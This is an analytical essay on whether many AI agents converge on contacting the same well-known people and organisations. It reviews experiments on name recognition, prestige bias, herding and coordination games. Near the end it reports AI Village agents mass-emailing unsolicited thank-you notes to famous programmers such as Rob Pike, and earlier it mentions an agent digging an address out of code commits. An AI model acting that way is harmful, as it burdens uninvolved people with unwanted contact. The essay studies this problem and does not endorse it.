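| Originators of named methods | 65% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| People credited in the safety report on GPT-5 | 9% |

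Li and Shi argue that models recognise people whose names are attached to something distinctive, such as a tool, a method or a prizewinning paper. An olympiad medal is much rarer than a research job, but it doesn't attach the winner's name to anything of that kind. The thing itself usually scores higher than its maker. For example, the search company Perplexity scored 89% and its founder, Aravind Srinivas, scored 75%. Among 603 working researchers, no measure of citations explained much more than a fifth of the variation in recognition.

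Recognition also depends partly on where people work. Models recognised computer science faculty at MIT and Berkeley better than faculty with similar numbers of citations at the University of California's San Diego and Irvine campuses. Li and Shi think this is because more people write about the MIT and Berkeley faculty online in English. They also tested 258 news events and found that peak public attention mattered more than how long the attention lasted, so models can recognise something that was famous only briefly.

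Models don't always recognise the people humans would think of, which matters for excess concentration. A Chinese-language website that tracked US visa appointments had a peak audience of nearly a million, yet only 39% of the models recognised it. Its users told each other what the site did but wrote little about it by name. Many more models may recognise an open-source tool with far fewer users, which would make its maintainer a more likely target.

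### From a known name to an answer

To become a target, a person must be strongly associated with the agent's task, not just recognised by the model. Li and Shi supplied the names, but an agent with a security problem has to come up with one itself, and it is unlikely to choose a Nobel laureate in chemistry. These associations can be stronger in one direction. When Li and Shi asked about the maker of a well-known tool, models reliably mentioned the tool, but when they asked about the tool, models often left out the maker. An agent that finds a fault in a program may therefore name the project before any particular person. If one person reads all the project's mail, the agent's message still reaches that person.

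The most direct evidence comes from researchers who asked models to name experts. In the first *Whose Name Comes Up?* audit (2025), Barolo, Valentin and colleagues asked six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for experts in physics. They checked the answers against the publication records of the American Physical Society and OpenAlex. According to a summary by Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, the models favoured senior, highly cited researchers. (Later audits by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) and in the third *Whose Name Comes Up?* study tested more models and different kinds of prompt.)

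This supports premise 3, but a human physicist asked for leading physicists would also name senior people with many citations. We need to know whether models do this more than humans do.

The evidence on which people and organisations language models name is mixed. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the references that ten models supplied for academic writing. For each of two GPT-5 models, the median real reference had more than 1,000 citations. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of real references were free to read, compared with roughly half of all published research. Models seem to favour work that is both famous and easy to find in training data, though the preference for famous work was weakest in the two models that invented references most often.

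Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found less bias than they expected. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. Compared with the researchers' own list of important scholars, the names didn't include disproportionately many men, white people or researchers from rich countries. However, the researchers had chosen their list partly by citations, so a model could match it and still leave out nearly everyone. The study is also unclear about whether the models favoured highly cited papers. Its abstract reports that they recommended papers with more citations, but its results describe an average citation count below that of the papers on the researchers' list.

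Films are a clearer exception. Lichtenberg and colleagues (2024), cited by Jinadu and colleagues, found that language models recommended popular films less than traditional recommendation systems did, though this comparison was not with people. A film recommender also usually has information about its user's tastes that can justify an obscure choice, while an agent given a vague request for "an expert" does not.

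### What training favours

A model may know dozens of suitable names, and its later training affects which one it gives. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, preference training made copies of a model more alike. This training might favour famous names in particular, because raters are unlikely to mark down an answer for recommending a respected authority. No experiment has compared the names a model gives before and after preference training, but several have tested what influences the choices of fully trained models.

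Jinadu and colleagues tested the effect of a paper's prestige separately from its content. They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked them to choose the best paper for each question. The models saw each paper's title and abstract, along with signs of authority such as where it appeared, its citation count and how eminent its authors were. The researchers then swapped the signs of authority between prestigious and obscure papers without changing the titles or abstracts.

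The recommendation changed 39% of the time after the swap. Some of this is probably noise, because the models ran at their default settings, which can give different answers to the same question. The overall shift is more informative. Prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52% of the recommendations with their real details and 32.5% after the swap, while the obscure papers' share of recommendations rose from 12% to 20%. The swap set the appeal of the content against the appeal of the labels, and the two nearly cancelled out, which suggests that the labels mattered roughly as much as the content.

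Adding prestige to middling papers had much less effect. Papers with inflated details were chosen 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. These two models and Gemini 3 Flash were also the least affected by the swap. Their recommendations changed 22–27% of the time, compared with 63% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect this is because the leading companies fine-tune their models more extensively. If so, training can reduce a model's preference for prestige as well as increase it.

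The three leading models resisted prestige but still agreed with each other more than 60% of the time. Across all eight models, two models picked the same paper 44% of the time, compared with 10% if they had picked at random from ten. Some of this agreement must be because some papers fit the question better. Still, it is consistent with the earlier findings that more capable models are more alike, and it shows that agents can converge for reasons other than fame.

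Asking a model why it chose somebody won't reveal much. When Jinadu and colleagues told the models to judge only the content, the share of explanations that mentioned authority fell from 32% to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed when the labels were swapped fell only from 44% to 31%. A milder instruction to ignore fame made the three leading models' choices slightly more sensitive to the labels.

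In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) found a different kind of hidden preference. They had seven mostly small models choose among five invented family doctors, whose details they varied at random. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 increased the chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. Names that suggested a woman increased it by 2.5 points, and Black, Hispanic and South Asian names increased it by 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with white names. Similar studies of human employers have found discrimination in the opposite direction. The models almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity in their reasons.

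These doctors were fictional, so they had no fame. If real agents choose from a directory in the same way, they will converge on whoever has the best ratings. When candidates are nearly equal, a small shared preference will determine which one they choose.

### What a search returns

Agents with web access can search for a recipient instead of relying on memory. Searching could make their choices more varied, because it can turn up people who barely appeared in the training text, but it could also give every agent the same short list.

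In *Who Gets Named*, Žatuchin (2026) gave four models with web search 120 prompts asking for estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in cities in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. Each model answered every prompt five times, for 2,400 responses in total. About 26% of the responses named an individual. The rate was 38% for Grok 4.5 and 9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. For many such requests, then, an agent will write to a firm rather than an individual, and which of the two it writes to depends partly on the model.

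When the models named people, they could be very repetitive. Only 16 of the 140 responses about Irish insurance brokers named an individual, and 15 of those named the same person. To measure how concentrated the names were overall, Žatuchin compared the responses with a list of 939 professionals found through LinkedIn, of whom the models named just 26. The most frequently named person received 22% of the mentions, and the top three received 45%. This sample is small and uneven, because most of the matches came from Lithuania and Estonia, and the list contained few of the people the models named. But the professionals on it weren't celebrities, so search can evidently lead models to repeatedly name particular local people whom most of the public has never heard of.

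The sources that models cited may partly explain how this happens. Responses that named somebody took 3.5% of their citations from individual professionals' websites, compared with 0.9% for other responses. They also cited trade directories more often, but not employers' websites. An earlier version of the analysis had credited employers' websites, but that result disappeared after a correction to how citations were classified. The remaining differences are correlations, so they don't prove that setting up a website would get anyone named. Žatuchin runs a company that sells services related to visibility in AI answers.

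Search also introduces errors. Nearly 5% of the citations in answers about Warsaw pointed to local businesses in Warsaw, Indiana. Agents whose operators live in Poland could therefore contact a car dealer in Indiana. Many agents could make the same mistake, even on different models, because they may use similar search results.

The order of the results also matters. In Gillani and Baig's experiment, being first on the list raised a doctor's chance of being chosen as much as cutting the fee by $11. The effect is small, perhaps two percentage points, but the same person benefits every time if a directory always lists people in the same order.

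### Who can be reached

An agent that has chosen a name still needs an address, a contact form or an account to write to. This step can move the burden from the most famous person to the most reachable one. A celebrated cryptographer might have no public email address, while a lecturer's address is on a university page. (Agents sometimes dig deeper, and one running on Claude Opus found an address in code commits, the records of changes to a program.)

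Suppose 200 agents built on the same model each choose a cryptographer to write to. The model gives the most famous one a probability of 0.3 and a second one 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over 98 others. If all 100 have public addresses, the most famous cryptographer can expect 60 letters, the second 20 and each of the others about 1.2.

If nobody can find the famous cryptographer's address, the agents send those 60 letters to someone else. If they choose again with the same relative probabilities, the second cryptographer receives one-seventh of the 60, for a total of about 29. If every agent's next choice is the second cryptographer, all 60 go there and the total is 80. That is more than the famous cryptographer would have received, even though only one agent in ten chose the second cryptographer first. In this case, the overlap rate rises from about 0.10 to 0.16.

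Hiding one person's address may therefore protect them but put someone else at greater risk. The people most at risk are both fairly well known and easy to contact. Individual websites could increase the risk because they often include contact details and, if Žatuchin's correlation reflects a real effect, make models more likely to name their owners.

### Products, brands and businesses

Organisations are easier to study than people when the task is shopping, because the agent has to choose one product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and told agents to buy something that would suit a typical person. Each page showed eight real Amazon products in random order.

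The agents' purchases were concentrated, and some brands of stapler never sold, but different models had different favourites. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Even if Claude had split its other purchases evenly among the remaining seven watches, two Claude agents would have bought the same watch about a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they had picked among the eight at random.

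The researchers also varied the products' details to see what caused these choices. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the probability of buying a product from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

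Badges could lead agents on different models to choose the same products, because every model responds to them in the same direction. A preference for a certain column affects whichever product is there, so it would concentrate purchases only if the shop showed everyone the same page. The products a model favours can also change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially from some products to others, although the products were the same. A business or charity could likewise start or stop hearing from agents because of a model update it knew nothing about.

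These agents had to choose from eight options on a page. When the question is open, models may not name most organisations. Wilde (2026), as described by Žatuchin, tested recommendations of local businesses and health practices, mostly in southern Florida, and found that models never named about 99% of them. Chu and Hou (2026), also cited by Žatuchin, found that established brands have an advantage in what models recommend. Premise 3 predicts this, although customers often favour established brands too.

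This evidence does not cover charities. A request for "a good charity" is much vaguer than a request for a stapler, and there is no price or star rating to narrow the choice. Fame might therefore matter more, but we can't use results from a shop to estimate how much.

### Do different models have the same favourites?

If the models have different favourites, a mixture of them will spread the mail across more recipients, as in the earlier example of two models. Whether their favourites differ seems to depend on whether we compare the names they have learned or the names they choose.

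Models largely recognise the same names. In Li and Shi's data, differences between names explained 56% of the variation in recognition, and differences between models explained 9%. The researchers also asked models from three companies which of two names they recognised better, and used the answers to rank the names. The rankings from different companies' models had a correlation of about 0.9. They matched a name's general fame much more closely than what the particular model could say about it.

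Choices vary more, and the shopping agents often disagreed about the best product. Žatuchin's earlier study of 50 brands found that three families of models agreed on the top recommendation about 42% of the time. In the study of estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers, at least two models named somebody from the LinkedIn list in 31 cases. In nine of these (29%), all the models that did so gave exactly the same names. The 31 cases came from only 11 prompts, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

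Mixing models should therefore help somewhat, but less than it would if each had learned about a different set of people. It will probably help most where many candidates are about equally prominent, and least where one name dominates a subject, because every model will have learned that name.

### The missing experiment

The evidence supports a version of premise 3 in which fame is one influence among several. Models have far more information about some people than others, and signs of authority affect their responses, but ratings, search results and available addresses can all lead agents to somebody less famous. None of these experiments followed agents all the way from an open request to a message in somebody's inbox.

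A direct test would give several hundred separate agents the same task, such as getting an expert's opinion on a security flaw, and count whom they tried to contact. The researchers could intercept the messages so that no real expert had to read them. They would need to record the first person each agent considered as well as the final recipient, to show how much the search for an address changed the choice. If 30% of agents chose the most popular expert, a sample of 100 agents would be enough to estimate that share to within about nine percentage points. The researchers would also need to give people the same task for comparison. No published study appears to have run this test, so estimates of how many agents would write to the same person still rely on experiments about papers, doctors and watches.

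## Whether agents avoid a crowd or join it

Premise 4 is that agents don't spread out without help. That may depend on whether they can see each other's choices. An agent that sends a private email usually can't, while one that posts on a public page can see what others have posted there.

### The El Farol problem

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, the same group of people decide separately whether to go. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, the bar is enjoyable only if attendance stays below a threshold, and people can't consult one another, so they have to predict the crowd from past attendance. If they all use the same method of prediction, then whenever it forecasts a quiet night, everybody goes, which packs the bar and makes the forecast wrong.

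The El Farol bar problem is a classic case of anti-coordination. Writing to an expert is similar, because the expert's time is limited, like the space in the bar.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, simulated the bar with 20 language-model agents that could talk to each other. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report that attendance in that simulation hovered slightly above capacity. They ran their own version with only three or four agents. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, point out that Mori and Johnson's agents coordinated worse than agents that chose at random at a suitable rate.

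### The Minority Game

Chong and colleagues used a simplified version of El Farol called the Minority Game. An odd number of agents choose side A or side B at the same time, and the side with fewer agents wins. Each winner gains a point and each loser loses one. The agents then play again, knowing which side won each of the last three rounds and how they did.

The researchers wanted to know how much a better model helps once many competitors have it too. They imagined a group in which most agents run a weaker model and the rest run a stronger one. After any run of results, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, say A. Each picks A with probability ½ + ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how predictable they are. A stronger agent detects the lean and picks the other side, B, with probability *q*, which measures how reliable it is.

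Suppose ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8. Then 60% of the weaker agents pick A, and 80% of the stronger ones pick B. A lone stronger agent in a large group wins about 80% of the time, because B is nearly always the emptier side. But B fills up as more agents use the stronger model. In a group of 100 with 25 stronger agents, we would expect A to have 45 weaker and 5 stronger agents, and B to have 30 weaker and 20 stronger ones. The two sides are then equal, so the stronger model no longer has an advantage.

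The general formula comes from balancing two pulls. Each weaker agent adds 2ε to A's lead on average (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the example), and each stronger agent takes away 2*q* − 1 (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). If *f* is the share of agents that run the stronger model, the pulls cancel when 2ε(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*. Solving for *f* gives the threshold

*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

which is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 in the example.

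Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the stronger agents take each other into account. Chong and colleagues worked out two extremes. In the *herding* benchmark, every stronger agent keeps following the same rule, however many of them there are. When 40 of the 100 agents are stronger, B has 56 agents and loses. The stronger agents lose 0.6 points a round on average, while the weaker ones gain 0.2.

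In the *sharing* benchmark, the stronger agents split between A and B so that B stays just under half full. About 26 of the 40 go to B and win, and the other 14 go to A and lose. On average, the stronger agents gain 0.3 points a round, while the weaker agents lose 0.2. Beyond the threshold, then, the stronger agents are herding if they do worse than the weaker ones and spreading out if they do better.

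The researchers then ran a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. The table shows the stronger agents' average payoff per round minus the weaker agents', next to the difference each benchmark predicts for a group of this size. The last column is for a rival explanation, in which the stronger agents share a rule that ignores the crowd.

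| Stronger agents out of 11 | Measured | Herding | Sharing | Shared rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The measurements are close to the herding predictions and, with two or more stronger agents, far from the sharing predictions. The lone agent had a relative advantage of 0.11 but still lost 0.13 points a round, because most agents lose in every round and average payoffs are usually negative. The correlation between the stronger agents' choices was about 0.24, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated.

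When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points a round. Agents tossing coins would each lose about 0.25, and agents running the weaker model lost 0.26. The stronger model was therefore worse than chance at avoiding copies of itself.

This is a small study of one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs for each combination. The result for six stronger agents comes from two runs, which gave −0.25 and −0.41. The lone agent's advantage has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be luck.

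The rival explanation also fits nearly as well as herding. Six agents out of 11 are a majority, so any habit they share will put them on the losing side. The stronger agents chose against the weaker agents' lean 54% of the time, about midway between the 60% expected from herding and the 50% expected from a rule that ignores the crowd. The distinction matters little for correlated targeting, because a shared habit is enough to produce it.

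### Why randomness is not a complete cure

Identical agents in identical situations need some source of difference to split up. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that without randomness they provably can't get the best payoff in tasks that require them to act differently. Chong and colleagues therefore repeated the pilot with an added prompt line that gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 every round. The agents could use the number in any way or ignore it.

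The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but it hardly changed with three. The advantage didn't return in any of these cases, and the lone agent lost its advantage. With six stronger agents, the gap shrank from −0.33 to −0.24, but only one run supports the second figure. The agents seem to have made little use of the numbers. The stronger agents' choices matched the rule of picking A whenever the number was below one half in 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

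Even agents that followed their numbers perfectly would still have to decide how often to randomise. In the earlier example, suppose each stronger agent tosses a coin half the time and otherwise follows its rule. Its pull towards B halves from 0.6 to 0.3, so the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The stronger agents now lose only when they make up more than 40% of the group. At a share of 80%, they would have to toss a coin for about 92% of their choices to avoid losing. A fixed rate only raises the share at which the reversal happens, and an agent that doesn't know how many copies are playing can't tell what rate it needs.

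Choosing a recipient is easier when many are equally suitable. If there are 100 equally suitable experts, each agent can pick one at random and lose nothing, however many other agents there are. The choice is harder when one expert is better than the rest. Some agents should then write to her, but the right number depends on how many are looking for an expert, which none of them knows.

Newer models are much better at using random numbers. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put copies of a model into groups of four, with no communication between copies, and gave each group the goal of having about a third of its members take part in something. When each copy received a private random number, it took part if the number was below one third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers from three models.

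The same skill backfired when the copies had an input in common. Many computer systems label agents and records with long identifiers that look random. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated an identifier as a random number without being told to, and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the range. This spread the copies out well when each had a private identifier. But when all four copies saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's. Independent choices would have matched in about 20% of groups.

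Telling the agents to choose at random, independently of each other, lowered these figures only to 61% and 69%. Sol and the Gemini models also responded alike to the same identifier, so mixing models might not help, though Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups. If hundreds of agents read the same web page and each used a number on it to make a "random" choice from the same list of contacts, many of them could choose the same person, though the experiment didn't test choices of people.

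### Asking models to name something different

These games have two options, while an agent looking for a recipient may have hundreds. The main experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* is closer to that situation, because its 301 people and 16 models answered 12 open-ended questions, such as naming any city or any professional athlete. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In another, participants were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with, and in a third, for giving a different one. The table shows the overlap rate defined earlier, which is how often two participants gave the same answer.

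| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models agreed less than half as often when they were rewarded for differing, but copies that were trying to differ still agreed almost twice as often as people who weren't trying to.

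When the task was to give different answers, the models usually wrote in their reasoning, correctly, that they should avoid obvious answers and look for obscure ones. But copies of the same model tend to find the same obscure answers. When asked for a geometric shape, the models mostly answered "triangle" or "circle" if any answer would do. When they had to differ, the most common answer was "pentagon", at 20% of answers.

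The question about athletes comes closest to choosing a person. When any answer would do, 68% of the models' answers were LeBron James, compared with 19% of people's. People most often chose Michael Jordan (25%). Both groups know many athletes, so this is good evidence that models concentrate more than people do on one famous person, at least for a question with nothing at stake. When differing from others was rewarded, LeBron James's share fell to 13% among models and 7% among people.

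The favourite's share of the choices can't be lower than the overlap rate or higher than its square root. If 200 copies each sent one letter, with an overlap rate of 27%, the favourite would get between 54 and 104 letters. At the human rate of 4%, it would get between 8 and 40. These figures are only illustrations, because the rates are averages over models and questions, and some of the questions, such as naming a month, have few possible answers.

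When copies of the same model were rewarded for choosing differently, how often they agreed varied widely by model. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, and copies of the small model Gemma 3 27B 93%. The ten *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering, averaged 17%, and the other six averaged 44%. All sixteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may well do better.

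The researchers also tried several ways of increasing the variety:

- Telling the models that they faced an identical copy lowered their agreement by only 2 percentage points.
- Setting the temperature as high as possible lowered it more, but not to the human level.
- Giving the copies different personas, with ages and occupations taken from the human participants, also left them behind people.
- Asking a model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random brought agreement down to 12%, compared with 26% for the same models when they were simply trying to differ.

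The last result suggests that the models can list dozens of names but choose the same few unless something makes them go through the list.

Ordinary requests to an agent don't mention that others are choosing, let alone reward the agent for choosing differently, so the 58% figure may be a better guide to them than the 27%. Part of the difference between the two figures comes from how much the models thought, because the researchers told the models to think thoroughly only when there was a reward. When they gave the same instruction without a reward, agreement was 45%.

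### Knowing that the other player is a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds of several games without communicating, and told each that the other players were running the same model. They compared the results with a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A score of 0 is the equilibrium payoff, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst.

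Knowing that the other player was a copy helped models in games that reward matching. The hardest game was anti-coordination, where the two players must choose different actions. Several models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, much worse than players choosing independently at random. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two leading commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86.

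That score is surprisingly high. Two copies with exactly the same prompt can't do better than choosing at random, so something must have differed between them. The paper describes the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels would be enough to coordinate them, since Player 1 could take the first action and Player 2 the second. However, its discussion section says that the copies had no such labels. Agents that belong to strangers have no agreed numbering, so they couldn't use labels in this way to choose different recipients.

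The models also did much worse in larger groups. When two teams of two or three agents each had three possible actions, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of these tests because of the cost, so we don't know whether those models, which succeeded with one copy, would also succeed with several.

A label helps only if it specifies what each agent should do. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect coloured balls from a table. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. The copies reached for the same conspicuous ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. At a temperature of 0, they never finished the task, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels didn't specify which balls each copy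 should collect.

Raising the temperature separated the copies only on some turns. Asking each copy to predict the other's next move helped more, but their predictions were right only about 30% of the time when they had to split up.

With two agents and 100 recipients, however, the agents would choose different people 99% of the time if each picked at random, with every recipient equally likely. Choosing whom to write to is easier than the ball game in this respect, because the agents only need to stop favouring the same few people and can still collide occasionally.

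### When agents can see the crowd

All these agents chose without seeing what the others were choosing. Agents that can see earlier choices might avoid the popular options, but they might also take popularity as a sign of quality. This can produce a *cascade*, in which later choosers follow the visible choices of earlier ones.

The best-known experiment on cascades among people is Music Lab, by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006). Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the visitors into separate "worlds". In some, they could see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song, and in others they couldn't. When the counts were visible, hits became bigger and harder to predict, and a song could be a hit in one world and not in another.

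Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about them in training. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Every model had 17 worlds of its own:

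- In one world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw any counts. This measured the songs' appeal when agents judged them independently.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had, with the songs in random order ("weak influence").
- In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the most recommended songs were also at the top of the list ("strong influence").

The researchers used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far the visible counts moved each world away from independent judgement. A song with a share *p* of the recommendations when the counts are visible and *s* when they are hidden contributes *p* × log(*p*/*s*), and the divergence is the sum over all 48 songs. It is zero if visible counts do not change any song's share. A song that rose from 2% of recommendations to 20% would add about 0.46, using natural logarithms.

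The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human figure from Music Lab under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio is smaller under strong influence because people also respond strongly to a list ordered by popularity. They may do so partly because they tend to pick songs near the top of any list, which most of the models did not.

Early choices mattered a great deal for some models. In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, songs' shares among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among later agents. The songs' independent appeal had a correlation of only 0.118 with their final shares. If agents chose people in this way, one person would still get most of the letters, but fame would not be a good guide to who it was, because a few early choices could make an obscure expert the favourite.

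Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. In the models' worlds, the match did not improve on average under strong influence.

Several reasoning models were exceptions to the general pattern. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level under strong influence. Results usually varied more across worlds for models than for people, but under strong influence they varied slightly less for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, putting popular songs at the top of the list didn't increase the divergence. However, GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, diverged more under strong influence than some models without reasoning.

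The comparison with people is rough because the human participants heard real songs and downloaded as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A fair comparison would need people to do the agents' version of the task.

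### Two trends that pull apart

The exceptions are part of a wider trend in which more capable models followed visible crowds less. Using an index of general capability, Hashemi and colleagues found a rank correlation between capability and divergence of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. This suggests that cascades will become a smaller problem as models improve.

But the same experiment may show an opposite trend when there is no crowd to follow. The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally the recommendations were spread. It is 0 if every song gets the same share and close to 1 if one song gets them all.

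| Type of model | Counts hidden | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

With the counts hidden, the reasoning models' recommendations were more concentrated than the other models', and both were far more concentrated than the human figure of 0.187. With the counts visible, the other models' recommendations were more concentrated than the reasoning models'. The reasoning models had more similar preferences at the start, but they were less influenced by other agents' choices.

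This is consistent with the earlier findings that more capable models trade more alike (Ross and colleagues) and that more accurate ones share more of their mistakes (Kim and colleagues). The naming experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* is counter-evidence. When any valid answer would do, copies of the reasoning models agreed 51% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the other models. But reasoning and capability are different, and copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the more capable models in that experiment, agreed 89% of the time, one of the highest rates. The evidence that crowd-following falls is therefore stronger than the evidence that shared taste rises.

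If both trends are real, improving models will change how correlated targeting happens without necessarily reducing it. Fewer agents will follow others in writing to someone, but more may independently decide to write to the same person. Hiding the counts would then do little to help, because those decisions don't depend on them.

### From songs and games to people

Choosing a person differs from the choices in these experiments in ways that could reduce or increase crowding. In the song experiment, agents had no reason to avoid a popular song, because one more recommendation harms nobody. An agent that could see an expert's 400 unanswered letters might well try somebody else, and Hashemi and colleagues' results don't rule this out.

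The Minority Game penalises crowding, but it also gives agents information they rarely have in practice. They know the rules and how many others are playing, and they learn after every round whether they chose the crowded side. Even with this information, copies of the stronger model failed to spread out. An agent that emails an expert and gets no reply can't tell whether the expert received 60 other emails, is on holiday or wasn't interested, so it has much less to learn from.

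The naming questions are the closest match because they are open-ended and one asks for a person. But every copy had the same prompt and no notes or search results, so the 58% agreement rate is probably too high for most real tasks. For agents that can't see one another, premise 4 is well supported for the older models in these tests. It is less certain for the newest ones, which can spread out well when each copy receives its own random number or label, though ordinary requests to find an expert seldom include either.

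## Agents writing to the same well-known people and charities

The best-documented cases of agents choosing real people to write to come from the AI Village, whose agents talk in a shared group chat. On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, gave its ten agents the goal of doing as many acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people during Christmas week. In his message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he strongly recommended working in many different directions and told the agents to "avoid all clustering on the same attempt". If they noticed others clustering, they were to advise them to split up. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

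Each agent ran on a different model. Four used versions of Anthropic's Claude, three used OpenAI's GPT-5 family, two used Google's Gemini and one used DeepSeek. The week therefore shows what related models did after someone asked them to spread out, but it can't show how copies of a single model behave.

The agents started by dividing up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 would write to members of the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would write to the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs. A Claude Sonnet agent wrote to 14 craft bloggers on the second day. Haiku and Opus sent far more messages, nearly all of them thank-you notes.

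| Date | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 24 emails | 11 emails, the first to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains the code library core-js |
| 23 December | 31 emails | 12 emails |
| 24 December | Recipients included Linus Torvalds, Brendan Eich and Paul Graham | No count published |
| 25 December | Recipients included Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton | Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike |

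Torvalds created the Linux operating system and Eich created JavaScript, so within two days Haiku had switched from writing to people in the AI community to writing to the kind of people Opus had chosen.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, recovered the agents' logs of Opus's Christmas Day from data that the project's website loads. Opus emailed Hejlsberg, the creator of C#, at 10:14 am Pacific time, van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28, and Pike, a co-creator of the language Go, at 10:43. It then wrote that it was looking for a fourth recipient, "perhaps" Eich, Torvalds or Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix. Haiku had emailed two of those three the day before. Neither Willison's extracts nor AI Digest's account records Opus then writing to any of them, so the evidence shows that the two agents' shortlists overlapped, but not that both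 agents wrote to the same person.

That shortlist is good evidence for premise 3 all the same. Opus described each candidate by what he had created, apparently before looking for anybody's address. Fame came first and the search for an address second, at least for this agent on this day. (A person who had to thank programmers at Christmas would probably think of the same names, so the shortlist doesn't show excess concentration.)

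It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the agents shared a chat. If Haiku announced there that it had thanked Torvalds, the two choices weren't independent, since the message could have led Opus to consider Torvalds too, or could equally have led it to pick somebody else.

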